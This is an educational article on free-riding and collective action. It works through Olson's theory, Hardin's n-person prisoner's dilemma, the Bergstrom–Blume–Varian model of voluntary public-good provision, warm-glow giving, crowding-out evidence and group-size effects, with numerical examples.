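# Free-riding and collective action: formal models, experiments and Ostrom's behavioural approach

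## Public goods, free-riding and Olson's argument

Collective action is what people do together to get something they all want, such as a cleaner river, a higher wage or a law in their favour. It often fails even when every member would gain more from success than they would have to contribute. The usual explanation is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared good without contributing to it. A driver who buys a cheap, dirty car still breathes the cleaner air that other drivers paid for. The economist Mancur Olson stated the problem in general form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and researchers have argued since then about where his conclusion holds.

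### The basic terms

A public good is available to every member of a group, none of whom can be excluded, and one person's use does not reduce what is left for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the way for all passers-by, however many there are. It is also hard to keep boats out of a fishery, but each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the others. Economists call this kind of resource a common-pool resource. People tend to supply too little of a public good and to take too much from a common-pool resource.

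Olson used a wider definition. He called a good public if, once one member of a group had it, nobody could feasibly keep it from the others. This included goods that are diminished by use, because his argument depends only on exclusion. He also tied the definition to a particular group, so a parade is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route but a private one for people who must buy a seat in the stands.

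The remaining terms come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Suppose ten friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. The lobster costs $20 more than the pasta, but each friend values it at only $5 more. Ordering it adds $2 to a friend's own share of the bill. A rational egoist, meaning an agent who calculates correctly and cares only about their own material payoff, therefore orders the lobster and comes out $3 ahead. Lobster is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. When all ten reason this way, each pays $20 extra for something worth $5 extra. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which self-interested choices leave everyone worse off than an available alternative would.

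Ten lobster orders are also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. An equilibrium does not require dominant strategies. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but neither side is a dominant strategy because each driver's best choice depends on which side the others use.

### Interest groups before 1965

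Several earlier writers saw the free-rider problem in particular cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, David Hume described it in 1739–40. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. John Stuart Mill used similar reasoning to defend legal limits on the working day.

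Most students of politics did not apply this reasoning to interest groups. Arthur Bentley's *The Process of Government* (1908) treated policy as the result of groups pushing against one another, with larger interests tending to win. Olson recounts one of Bentley's examples, in which a few owners of heavy wagons are wearing out a town's roads. Bentley thought the mass of taxpayers was "bound to win" in the end and force the owners to fit wider tyres, even though many taxpayers might not know of the dispute. David Truman later argued that hardship and economic upheaval lead people to form associations. He also thought that even unorganised groups restrain organised ones, because politicians know that the unorganised groups could organise if provoked.

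On this view, inaction needed explaining. *Formal Models of Collective Action* (Oliver, 1993) reports that social scientists usually said either that the people concerned did not really share an interest, or that they were apathetic or lacked the organisation, education or resources to act on it.

### Olson's argument

Olson objected that the group theorists' conclusion about groups does not follow from their premise about individuals. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry summarising his theory, Olson (2008) uses the example of farmers who all want a tariff on imports of their crop. If the tariff passes, every grower gets the higher price, including those who never paid dues to the farm lobby. But each farmer who contributes has to pay the dues himself, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes.

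Suppose 10,000 farmers would each gain $1,000 from the tariff, and a lobbying campaign certain to succeed would cost $1 million, or $100 per farmer. If each $100 raises the chance of success by one in 10,000, a farmer who pays $100 gets an expected return of ten cents. The same farmer would pay, though, if $100 alone secured the tariff. If all the farmers are rational egoists, they keep their money and the lobby gets nothing.

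Olson anticipated the objection that a sensible member would pay for fear that others would stop paying too. He compared a large organisation to a competitive market. All the firms in an industry would gain from a higher price, yet each expands its output until the price falls. No single firm's output noticeably affects the price, so its rivals don't react to it. Likewise, when one member of a large organisation stops paying dues, nobody else's burden noticeably increases. To those who thought loyalty or ideology would make members contribute, Olson replied that no major state in modern history has managed to live on voluntary contributions, even though governments can draw on patriotism and supply law and order, which everybody needs. This is good evidence that voluntary giving falls far short of what a state costs, but it doesn't show that people would give nothing.

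Olson argued that a rational egoist in a large group will contribute only in response to coercion or some other selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether that person contributed. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations have collected dues by deducting them from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurance companies pay to farmers. Medical associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Olson concluded that the political strength of such bodies is a by-product of these other activities, since members join for the private benefit and their dues fund the lobbying. These examples fit his argument but are weak evidence for it, because nearly every large organisation gives its members something that outsiders do not get, and finding such a benefit does not establish that people joined for it. Oliver also stresses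 the logical difficulty that somebody has to pay for the incentive.

Olson thought some groups differed from the farmers because one member would gain enough to buy the good alone. Let V be what a good is worth to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the benefit that one member receives. That member gains F × V and will buy the good alone if F × V is greater than C. Suppose a good is worth $1,000 to a group and costs $150. A member who receives a fifth of the benefit gains $200 and will pay the whole bill. If ten members share the benefit equally, each gains $100 and none will pay the whole bill.

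Olson sorted groups into three types on this basis:

- **Privileged groups** have at least one member who gains enough to pay for the good alone. They will probably get it without any organisation, although he conceded that the members might each hold back in the mistaken belief that someone else would pay.
- **Intermediate groups** have no such member, but they are small enough for people to notice who is paying and who is not. The ten members above might strike a bargain or might fail to, and Olson thought that either could happen.
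- **Latent groups**, such as a country's consumers, are so large that nobody notices one member's contribution or its absence. Nobody has a reason to react to it, and only selective incentives will get the group to act.

Intermediate and latent groups therefore differ in whether members notice if one of them contributes or not. Olson expected this to become less noticeable as groups grow, a claim that later critics dispute. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and one of his best-known critics, records that his argument came to be called the "zero contribution thesis". The label fits only latent groups. Olson expected many small groups to provide some of the collective good, though usually less than would be best for their members.

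### A prisoner's dilemma with many players

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma in game theory, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and invite each to confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing saves a prisoner one year if the other stays silent and five years if the other confesses, so it is the dominant strategy, and both end up serving five years when they could have served one. A common view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, is that the story illustrates a conflict between individual and group rationality.

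Russell Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, showed that under Olson's assumptions both latent and intermediate groups face this same game with n players in place of two. A group of five is enough to see how it works. Each person can contribute or not. A contribution costs the contributor 8 and gives every one of the five, contributor included, a benefit of 5. One person's payoff then depends on how many of the other four contribute:

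| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from not contributing | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from contributing | −3 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 |

In every column the upper figure is larger by 3, because contributing costs 8 and returns only 5 to the contributor. Not contributing is the dominant strategy, so five rational egoists contribute nothing and earn 0 each. If all five had contributed, each would have earned 17.

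The same numbers, with gains and losses swapped, describe a common-pool resource. Suppose that each of five herders can put cattle on a shared pasture. Doing so earns the owner 8, but the lost grass reduces the payoff of every herder, including the owner, by 5. Each herder therefore gains 3 by grazing cattle, whatever the others do. All of them do so, and each ends up with 8 − 25 = −17. If none had, each would have ended up with 0.

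Recasting the problem as a game brought out two points that are harder to see in Olson's prose. First, intermediate and latent groups have the same logic. Hardin held that they differ only statistically, in how often cooperation occurs. Second, he proved that universal payment is a Condorcet choice among the realizable outcomes, meaning that it would beat each of the others in a majority vote, which explains the word "agreeable" in his title. In the five-person game, everyone earns 17 if all pay. Only a lone free rider, who earns 20 while the other four pay, would vote against universal payment, and would lose four to one. The result depends on which outcomes are on the ballot and on how valuable the good is. If each contribution of 8 returned only 2 to each person, universal payment would leave everyone with 2. Three free riders would get 4 each if the other two paid, so they would vote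 against universal payment and win by three to two.

American unions provide an example of people voting for something they would not do unprompted. For several years after 1947, a union that wanted a "union shop", a workplace where employees must join the union, first had to win a secret ballot of the workers. Olson reports that in the first four years workers authorised 44,795 union shops and unions won 97 per cent of the ballots. Yet in the union branches studied, often fewer than 5 per cent of members came to meetings. In one district of the machinists' union, attendance collapsed after the union stopped fining absentees, and only 29 per cent of the members surveyed were satisfied with the turnout. The survey's researchers inferred that the members were probably inconsistent. Olson thought them perfectly rational, because each wanted meetings to be well attended but had nothing to gain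 by adding to the attendance. The machinists are stronger evidence than the ballots, because the ballots and the attendance figures come from different sets of workers, whereas the machinists were dissatisfied with a low turnout that they themselves were causing.

### The linear public goods game

The five people above could only contribute or refuse. Experimenters generally want to know how much people give, and their standard tool is the linear public goods game. Each of n players receives an endowment e and decides how much of it to put into a common account. Every unit in the account pays the same return, m, to every member of the group, including the person who put it there. Economists call m the marginal per capita return. If player i contributes gᵢ, then

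payoff of player i = e − gᵢ + m × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Each unit a player contributes pays m to every one of the n players, including the contributor. The contributor gives up 1 and gets back m, so their own earnings change by m − 1. When m is below 1 this is a loss, and it is the same loss however much the others give, so contributing nothing is dominant. The group's total earnings change by m × n − 1, which is a gain when m × n is above 1. There is a dilemma only when both conditions hold. If m were above 1, a rational egoist would contribute everything, and if m × n were below 1, each contribution would reduce the group's total earnings.

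In an example game, four players have 20 tokens each and m = 0.4, so m × n is 1.6. Each player earns 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. A player who keeps all 20 while the other three give everything earns 44, and a player who gives everything while the others give nothing earns 8.

*Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives an example with the same structure and a higher return. Four farmers can each pay $10 towards an irrigation project, and every $10 raises the value of each farmer's crop by $8, so m is 0.8 and m × n is 3.2. If two others pay, a farmer gains $16 by not paying and $14 by paying. If all four pay, each gains $22. Each dollar contributed costs the farmer a net 20 cents, compared with 60 cents when m is 0.4, but a rational egoist contributes nothing whenever m is below 1.

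### What the prediction of zero contributions assumes

Few of Olson's critics reject the core of his argument. Oliver writes that all theorists would agree with him that unconnected, self-interested people won't contribute to an expensive good when their small contributions make no detectable difference to it. The dispute is over how many real situations fit that description. The prediction rests on four assumptions, and it may not hold if any one of them changes.

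The players care only about their own payoffs. In the five-person game, a contributor loses 3 and the other four people gain 20 in total. Someone who valued a dollar for another member at more than 15 cents of their own would always contribute. Such people may not be rare, since CORE Econ puts the share who cooperate in two-person prisoner's dilemmas played only once at around 20 per cent or more.

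They also meet only once. If the same five people expect to play again, contributing now may persuade others to contribute later, and a free rider has to weigh the 3 they save against what they might lose in future rounds.

In the five-person example, each unit contributed brings the same benefit however much others have given, but many goods do not work this way. The least careful participant determines how well a quarantine works, and Hume's meadow is of no use to either neighbour if it is only half drained. If the five-person good required all five contributions and four people had already contributed, the last person would get 17 by contributing and 0 by refusing, and so would contribute.

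Finally, the players cannot make binding commitments. Promises alone don't change what rational egoists do, since each still gains 3 by breaking their word. An enforceable contract that took effect only if all five signed would change their behaviour, because each would then get 17 by signing and 0 by refusing. Olson doubted that large groups could solve the problem this way. When any member can block the agreement, each can hold out for a bribe, and if enough members do, there is no agreement.

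## How much self-interested people contribute in equilibrium

In the linear public goods game, every unit contributed brings the contributor the same return, so someone who gains nothing by giving the first unit has no reason to give any. With most public goods, extra units lose value as the supply grows. A town with no street lamps gains a lot from the first few and very little from the five-hundredth. Rational, self-interested people will usually provide some of a good like this, but less than would be best for the group.

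Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out the standard version of this model in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), which economists call BBV.

### The individual's choice

Each person i has an income wᵢ and splits it between private consumption, xᵢ, and a contribution to the public good, gᵢ. One dollar buys one unit of the good, so the total supply, G, is the sum of everyone's contributions. Each person cares about xᵢ and G. They all choose at the same time, taking the others' contributions as fixed, and contributions can't be negative.

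How much a person gives depends on their marginal rate of substitution (MRS), which is the amount of private consumption they would give up for one more unit of the good. Someone with an MRS of 1.5 pays a dollar for a unit that is worth $1.50 to them, so they contribute it. As they go on contributing, the good becomes less scarce and their own consumption becomes scarcer, and their MRS falls. They stop when

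MRSᵢ = 1

Anyone whose MRS is 1 or less before they have given anything contributes nothing.

BBV proved that under very weak assumptions this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) note in their review of the model, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, that uniqueness requires the good to be "normal", meaning people want more of it when they are better off.

Suppose four people each have an income of 100 and the utility function

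ln x + ln G

An extra unit of private consumption adds 1/x to a person's utility and an extra unit of the public good adds 1/G, so the MRS is x/G. A contributor therefore stops giving when x = G. The four people are identical, so each contributes the same amount g, keeps 100 − g and enjoys a total of 4g:

100 − g = 4g

This gives g = 20. The group provides 80 units of the good, and each person has 80 left to spend on themselves.

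All four contribute, but each gives less because the others are giving. A person living alone would contribute 50. When the other three contribute 60 between them, the fourth person's best reply is 20, and if they contributed 100 or more, it would be zero.

### Samuelson's condition for efficiency

A supply of the good is efficient if no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson derived the condition that an efficient supply has to meet:

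MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = 1

The left side is what one more unit is worth to the whole group, since everyone benefits from it. The right side is what the unit costs. A contributor in the BBV model compares that cost with only their own benefit. If all n people contribute, each has an MRS of 1 and the sum is n. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, works through the two-contributor case, where the sum is 2. In the four-person example the sum is 4, so at a total of 80 the group is passing up units that cost a dollar each and are worth four dollars to its members.

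In the example, the sum equals 1 when total private consumption equals G. The group's income of 400 is then split into 200 for the public good and 200 for private consumption. If the four share the cost equally, each contributes 50 and keeps 50, which they all prefer to the equilibrium. To be as well off under voluntary giving, each would need an income of 125.

They can't reach this outcome if each person chooses separately. If three people contribute 50 each, the fourth does best by contributing nothing, keeping all 100 and enjoying the 150 units the others paid for.

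### Moving income between contributors

The model's best-known result is that redistributing money among contributors can leave the total contribution, and what each person keeps, unchanged. If 10 is moved from one of the four people, A, to another, B, then A has 90 and B has 110. In the new equilibrium A contributes 10, B contributes 30 and the other two still contribute 20 each. The total is still 80, and all four still have 80 for themselves.

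Neither A nor B has any reason to do otherwise. Before the transfer, A had an income of 100 and benefited from 60 units contributed by the others. Now A has 90 and benefits from 70 units. The sum is 160 either way, so A can still afford the same combination of private consumption and public good, and chooses it again. The same is true of B, whose income is 10 higher and who benefits from 10 fewer units from the others. This reasoning does not depend on logarithms. Economists call the result neutrality. Peter Warr first proved it in 1983, and BBV extended it.

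A tax has the same effect. Suppose the government takes 5 from each person and spends the resulting 20 on the public good. Each person cuts their contribution from 20 to 15, so the total is still 80. When government funding reduces private contributions, economists call it crowding-out. Here it is complete, because each dollar of public money displaces a dollar of private money.

Another surprising result of the model, listed in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007), is that contributors with the same preferences all end up with the same private consumption, whatever their incomes. So although B earns 20 more than A after the transfer, B is no better off.

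### When redistribution and taxes do change the total

Neutrality holds only if the same people contribute before and after the change and no contributor loses more than they were giving. Someone who gives 20 can offset a loss of 20 by giving nothing, but cannot offset a loss of 30. The table shows the four-person group under several policies, two of which exceed this limit.

| Policy | Contributions of A, B, C, D | Paid from tax | Total supply | Private consumption |
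|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 each |
| Move 10 from A to B | 10, 30, 20, 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 each |
| Tax each person 5 | 15, 15, 15, 15 | 20 | 80 | 80 each |
| Move 30 from A to B | 0, 47.5, 17.5, 17.5 | 0 | 82.5 | A 70, others 82.5 |
| Tax each person 25 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100 | 100 | 75 each |

Moving 30 from A to B raises the total supply of the public good, because A stops contributing and has to cut private consumption as well. Reversing that transfer would make incomes equal again but reduce the supply. A government that tries to top up voluntary giving with a tax of up to 20 per person adds nothing to the supply. To reach the efficient 200, it has to collect 50 from each person and pay for the whole supply itself.

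Crowding-out is also incomplete when the tax falls on people who were not contributing. Suppose that, after the transfer of 30, the government taxes A a further 10 and spends it on the good. The other three reduce their combined contributions from 82.5 to 75, so the total rises from 82.5 to 85, an increase equal to a quarter of the tax.

Taking money from people who contribute nothing can even make them better off, as Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler showed in 2000. To illustrate this with the same utility function, suppose one person has an income of $400 and ten others have $100 each. The rich person contributes $200 and the others nothing, because an extra unit costs a dollar and is worth only 50 cents to each of them. If each of the ten gives the rich person a dollar, the rich person contributes five of those ten dollars. Each of the ten has then paid a dollar for five extra units worth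 about $2.50 to them, and the rich person is better off too. None of the ten would do this alone, since one person's dollar adds only half a unit. Faias and colleagues point out that such transfers themselves require collective action.

Neutrality also fails for matching grants, which add public money to each dollar a person gives, because they lower the price of giving. Faias and colleagues report a proof that small matching grants make everyone better off whenever everyone contributes.

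### Charity in a large population

Economists also apply the BBV model to charity by letting G stand for something like help for the poor, which every donor values no matter who pays for it. They call such donors pure altruists, although the mathematics is the same as for rational egoists buying street lamps.

In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988), the economist James Andreoni proved that, in this model, the share of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the population grows. In the log example, a contributor keeps private consumption equal to G, so people with incomes above G contribute the excess and everyone else contributes nothing. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between 50 and 150. In a population of 100, G settles at about 134 and the richest 16 people contribute. With 10,000 people, G is about 148 and about 170 people contribute, which is less than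 2 per cent. With a million, the share is below 0.2 per cent. The share falls because a larger population has more rich people, whose gifts raise G and therefore the income above which people contribute. G never reaches 150, because at that level even the richest person would contribute nothing.

So a million people would together give less than the income of one of them. Charities such as the American Red Cross and National Public Radio, which Andreoni later used as examples, do not fit this prediction, because they collect small gifts from many people who are not rich. Allowing for differences in taste does not fix the model either, since Faias and colleagues cite a related result that only one type of person contributes in a large enough economy.

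Bernheim (1986) found neutrality implausible after working out its further implications. Suppose Ann gives only to a hospital, Carl gives only to a school and Beth gives to both. If the government moves $10 from Ann to Carl, Ann gives the hospital $10 less, Beth moves $10 of her gifts from the school to the hospital, and Carl gives the school $10 more. Both causes receive the same totals as before, and each person has the same amount left to spend, although Ann and Carl have no cause in common. With enough people like Beth, hardly any transfer between donors would have an effect. Bernheim attributed this implausible result to the assumption that people care about their own gifts only because of what the gifts add to the total.

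### Warm glow

Andreoni's reply was to drop that assumption. In Andreoni (1990), *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, and in a paper of the previous year, he supposed that people also get satisfaction from the act of giving, which he called a warm glow. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* sets out the three kinds of donor that his model allows:

- A pure altruist has utility U(x, G) and cares only about private consumption and the total.
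- A pure warm-glow giver has utility U(x, g) and cares about their own gift but not about the total.
- An impure altruist has utility U(x, G, g) and cares about all three.

An impure altruist values their own gift both because it adds to the public good, G, and for its own sake. Someone else's dollar adds to G but gives them no warm glow, so it is not a perfect substitute for a dollar of their own.

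Give the four people in the example a small warm glow by changing their utility function to

ln x + ln G + (1/12) ln g

A person now stops giving when 1/x = 1/G + 1/(12g). Each contributes 25 instead of 20, and the total is 100. If the government again taxes each person 5 and spends the money on the good, each cuts their gift to about 21.1. Cutting it by the full 5 would leave x and G unchanged but reduce their glow. The tax raises 20, but the total rises only to about 104.4, so crowding-out offsets 78 per cent of the tax.

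The model can also explain why so many people give, but only with some utility functions. If warm glow is logarithmic in the size of the gift, its marginal value grows without limit as the gift approaches zero, so everybody gives something however much others give. *Andreoni-Mcguire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving* examines donors who would stop giving if the total became large enough. If all donors are like this, crowding-out becomes complete again as the population grows. It stays incomplete in a large population only if a noticeable share of people behave like pure warm-glow givers. The warm-glow term could represent several motives, including the guilt, sympathy and social pressure that Andreoni mentioned, a sense of fairness, or a wish to return other people's generosity.

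### Measuring crowding-out

The most direct test for warm glow is whether people still give when their gift doesn't change how much the charity receives. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which participants could give part of $10 to a charity, but each dollar they gave reduced an anonymous helper's donation by a dollar, so the charity received the same amount whatever they did. They still gave about 20 per cent of their money on average. This is hard to explain without some satisfaction from giving, although a few may have wanted to save the helper money.

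Other experiments measure crowding-out by shifting money from the giver to the recipient in advance. In one, Gary Bolton and Elena Katok gave some participants $18 and their partners $2, and gave other pairs $15 and $5. A pure altruist who gave $5 in the first case would give $2 in the second, to reach the same final division. Gifts fell by only 74 cents for each dollar shifted. Estimates of crowding-out from similar experiments range from zero to 100 per cent.

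Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, showed that part of this spread could come from differences in how much money the charity already had when researchers took the measurement. When a charity has little money, an impure altruist gives mostly because the money is needed, so outside funding displaces nearly all of their gift. When it has plenty, they give mainly for the warm glow, so outside funding displaces less of their gift.

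To test this, they paired each of 85 students with a different child whose home had been damaged by fire. The student could give money for books, which the Red Cross would deliver, and a foundation added a fixed sum. Nobody else was buying books for the child, so the researchers controlled all giving by others. They then moved $6 from the student's budget to the foundation's donation. When this raised the donation from $4 to $10, crowding-out was 97 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from 100. When it raised the donation from $28 to $34, crowding-out was 82 per cent. Warm glow predicts this decline, but the evidence for the decline is moderate (p = 0.07). Based on estimates for individual students, the researchers classified 44 per cent as pure altruists, 39 per cent as impure altruists and 9 per cent as pure warm-glow givers.

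Crowding-out is usually much smaller outside the laboratory. *Government support and charitable donations*, a meta-analysis, found that about two-thirds of earlier estimates showed donations falling as government support rose. *Crowding out in context*, which presents the results, reports that each extra dollar of government support was associated with a 64-cent fall in donations in experiments and a 6-cent rise in other studies.

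What donors know may explain some of that gap. IZA World of Labor reports that in experiments with real charities, crowding-out was small when participants did not see where the outside money came from, and complete when the experimenters said they had taxed it from the participants' own funds. Few donors can trace a government grant back to their own taxes. Comparisons outside the laboratory can also mislead, because a charity with a good reputation may attract both grants and donations. A British study dealt with this by following 5,000 charities that had applied for National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. Successful applicants did not lose other income as a result, and medium-sized ones gained a little.

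Charities react to grants too. Andreoni and Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* and estimated crowding-out at about 72 per cent, which is close to the laboratory figures. But most of it arose because charities that won grants put less effort into raising money. Donors' own reactions accounted for between 30 per cent and slightly below zero, depending on which charities the study included. In *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, they used more detailed records from over 6,000 Canadian charities and found that grants left individuals' donations largely unchanged and mainly displaced other income, such as gifts from other charities. *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* even found that grants increased private donations to American nonprofit organisations, probably because donors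 took a grant as a sign that the organisation was good.

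## Whether larger groups provide less

Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". This combines three claims: that a large group will provide none of a good unless it has selective incentives, that a larger group will provide less in total than a smaller one, and that a larger group will fall further short of the amount that would be best for its members. Some can be true while others are false.

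Oliver objects that the first claim is true by definition if "large" only means that nobody notices a single member's contribution. Olson made a factual claim instead in a footnote, that the goods large groups want cost more than any one member's share of the benefit. Whether this is true depends on the good as well as the number of people.

### Adding people to the four-person example

In the four-person example, each person had an income of 100 and stopped giving when their private consumption equalled the total supply. With n such people, the same condition is

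100 − g = n × g

Each person therefore gives 100/(n + 1), and the total is 100n/(n + 1). The efficient supply uses half of the group's income, or 50n.

| People | Each gives | Total supply | Efficient supply | Total as share of efficient supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 200 | 40% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 500 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99.0 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

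The total rises towards 100 as the group grows, so the second claim is false here. The third is true, because the group provides only 2/(n + 1) of the efficient supply. The first is false, although each person's gift shrinks almost to nothing. Members of larger groups are also better off. In a group of 100, each person has 99 left to spend and enjoys 99 units of the good, compared with 80 of each in the group of four.

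Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, explained the rising total by an income effect. When other people give a dollar more, a contributor is in effect a dollar richer and wants more of both the public good and private consumption. In the example, the contributor cuts their own gift by only 50 cents, so a newcomer's gift displaces only part of what the others were giving. Olson had considered only the case in which people cut their gifts by the full dollar, and even then the total stays the same as the group grows. The economist Martin McGuire published a similar analysis in the same year.

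### Crowding and the cost of taking part

The second claim has more support when crowding reduces each member's benefit. Suppose that every doubling of the group reduces what each member gets from a given supply by about 7 per cent (formally, each person enjoys G/n^0.1). With the same utility function, people contribute as much as before, because crowding does not change how much private consumption they would give up for another unit of the good. But the amount each person enjoys peaks at about 72 in a group of nine, then falls to 62 in a group of 100, 50 in a group of 1,000 and 25 in a group of a million. Chamberlin called this the congestion effect.

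Contributions can fall as a group grows if members have to divide the good between them. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, imagine a university department where anyone may use any computer terminal, and a terminal costs $500. In a department of ten, a professor who buys one improves her own access by a tenth, so she will buy it if full access is worth more than $5,000 to her. In a department of 100, it would have to be worth more than $50,000. Oliver and Marwell accept Olson's reasoning for goods like this but think such goods are rare, because a buyer can usually keep them to herself. To prevent that in their example, they had to invent a rule against private terminals.

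A fixed cost of taking part, such as an evening spent at a meeting, can further reduce what a group provides. Suppose that members divide a good equally, that each unit costs a dollar, and that a share of s units is worth 16√s dollars to each member. Contributions stop when another dollar would bring the giver less than a dollar's benefit, which happens at a total of 64/n units in a group of n people. One person alone buys 64 units, but a group of 16 buys only four in total. Someone who paid for the whole supply would have a net gain of 64/n dollars. If taking part costs an extra dollar, nobody in a group of more than 64 people will contribute, and Olson's first two claims hold.

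If the good were instead a pure public good, so that each person enjoyed the full supply, one person could buy 64 units and come out $64 ahead however many others benefited, so the extra dollar would not deter them. Chamberlin likewise noted that a group's failure to overcome a fixed cost may have nothing to do with its size.

### Unequal groups

In these examples, everyone is alike. In a real group, a few members may be much richer or keener than the rest, and a larger group is likely to have more of them. Oliver and Marwell consider computer centres that could each join an international network if one user paid the whole fee. If one user in 100 is willing and able to pay, a centre with ten users has about a 10 per cent chance of having such a user. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 100 users, and a centre with 1,000 users almost certainly has at least one.

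A larger group may need fewer contributors. Suppose a software package costs $125 and the average user would give $5. If everyone would give exactly $5, buying it takes 25 people. If willingness to give varies around that average with a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 can cover the cost, while in a group of 10,000 the 16 most generous can.

These calculations treat each person's willingness to give as fixed. But if ten people would each pay the network fee alone, each has a reason to wait for one of the other nine to pay, a problem game theorists study in volunteering games. Oliver and Marwell also cite evidence from outside the models, including a study that found the size of a city's Black population was the best predictor of whether it had riots in the 1960s. This fits the idea that a larger group is more likely to contain enough people willing to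 act, but it is weak evidence about public goods because the study counted disturbances and did not measure what the group gained from them.

Olson drew a different conclusion from inequality. He thought that small groups tended towards the "exploitation" of the great by the small, meaning that the largest member pays more than its share of the cost. He said he intended no moral judgement by the word. Suppose that two allied countries have incomes of 300 and 100 and the same utility function as the four people. The larger country spends 150 on their common defence. The smaller one then spends nothing, because it already enjoys more defence than it would have bought for itself. Olson doubted that the larger country could bargain for a contribution by threatening to cut its own spending. It would lose more from the cut than the smaller country would, so the threat would not be believable.

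Olson and Richard Zeckhauser tested the idea on NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) and found that in 1964 the members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The pattern later weakened, and a common explanation is that NATO came to rely less on American nuclear deterrence, which protected every member, and more on conventional forces, which mainly protect the country where they are stationed. Olson's prediction also assumes that the largest member gains the most from the good. By 2025, Poland and the three Baltic states were all spending a larger share of their income on defence than the United States, probably because they border Russia, have more to fear from it and so value defence more.

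Small users of a common-pool resource may suffer more than large ones. Suppose one firm has three fishing boats and another has one, and each boat, like the herders' cattle, earns its owner 8 but reduces each firm's payoff by 5. All four boats go out. The larger firm earns 24 − 20 = 4, while the smaller one gets 8 − 20 = −12.

### Groups that compete with each other

Interest groups often have opponents, so their success depends on how much effort they make compared with the other side. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, quote an early argument by the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In his example, a measure takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person, who will fight hard for it while the thousand will hardly resist.

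In Esteban and Ray's model, several groups each want the government to choose a different policy. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort made by all groups. If a group with N members wins, each member receives

λP + (1 − λ)M/N

P is the public part of the prize, which every member enjoys in full. A 10 per cent tariff, for instance, gives each producer the same protection however many producers there are. M is the private part, such as a fixed sum of money, which the members divide equally. λ ranges from 0 for a wholly private prize to 1 for a wholly public one.

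Each member also decides how much effort, a, to put in. In the simplest version this costs them a^(1+α), where α measures how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If α is 0, every hour costs the same, while if α is 1, another hour costs twice as much for someone already working twice as hard.

Let θ be the public part's share of what each member would receive. Esteban and Ray proved that a larger group is more likely to win than a smaller one if, in the smaller group,

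θ ≥ 1 − α

with the two equally likely to win when the prize is wholly private and α is exactly 1. The condition is easiest to understand for a wholly private prize. Doubling the group halves what each member stands to gain, so each makes less effort. If α is 1, they make half as much, and twice as many people produce the same total. If α is above 1, each member's effort falls by less than half and the group's total rises.

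The table gives a group's chance of winning, according to the model, against a group half its size.

| α | Wholly private prize | Wholly public prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 56% | 61% |

Winning more often doesn't always make the members of a larger group better off. When the prize is wholly private, each member has a lower expected payoff than a member of the smaller group, because the prize is shared among more people.

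Esteban and Ray think α is usually well above zero, because people have only 24 hours in a day and those who can't easily borrow have to give up increasingly important spending as they contribute more. They infer, without testing it, that poorer people, who mostly contribute time, will form large lobbies, while richer people, who can contribute money, will form small ones. The model also assumes that the first few minutes of effort are almost no burden, so everybody does a little. If taking part had a fixed cost, many members of a very large group might do nothing, especially if the prize were mostly private.

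### Experiments on group size

Oliver argues that theorists find a size effect in a model only if they have built one into it. Larger groups will do worse if a person's payoff depends on the proportion of members who cooperate, or on a benefit divided by the size of the group, but better if it depends on the number who cooperate.

In the linear public goods game, an experimenter can enlarge the group while holding constant either m, each player's return from a contributed token, or the total return to the group. With four players and m = 0.4, each token contributed is worth 1.6 to the group. If the group grows to 40, keeping m at 0.4 raises that value to 16, while cutting m to 0.04 leaves it at 1.6. Rational egoists contribute nothing in any of these games, so any effect of group size must come from something other than rational self-interest.

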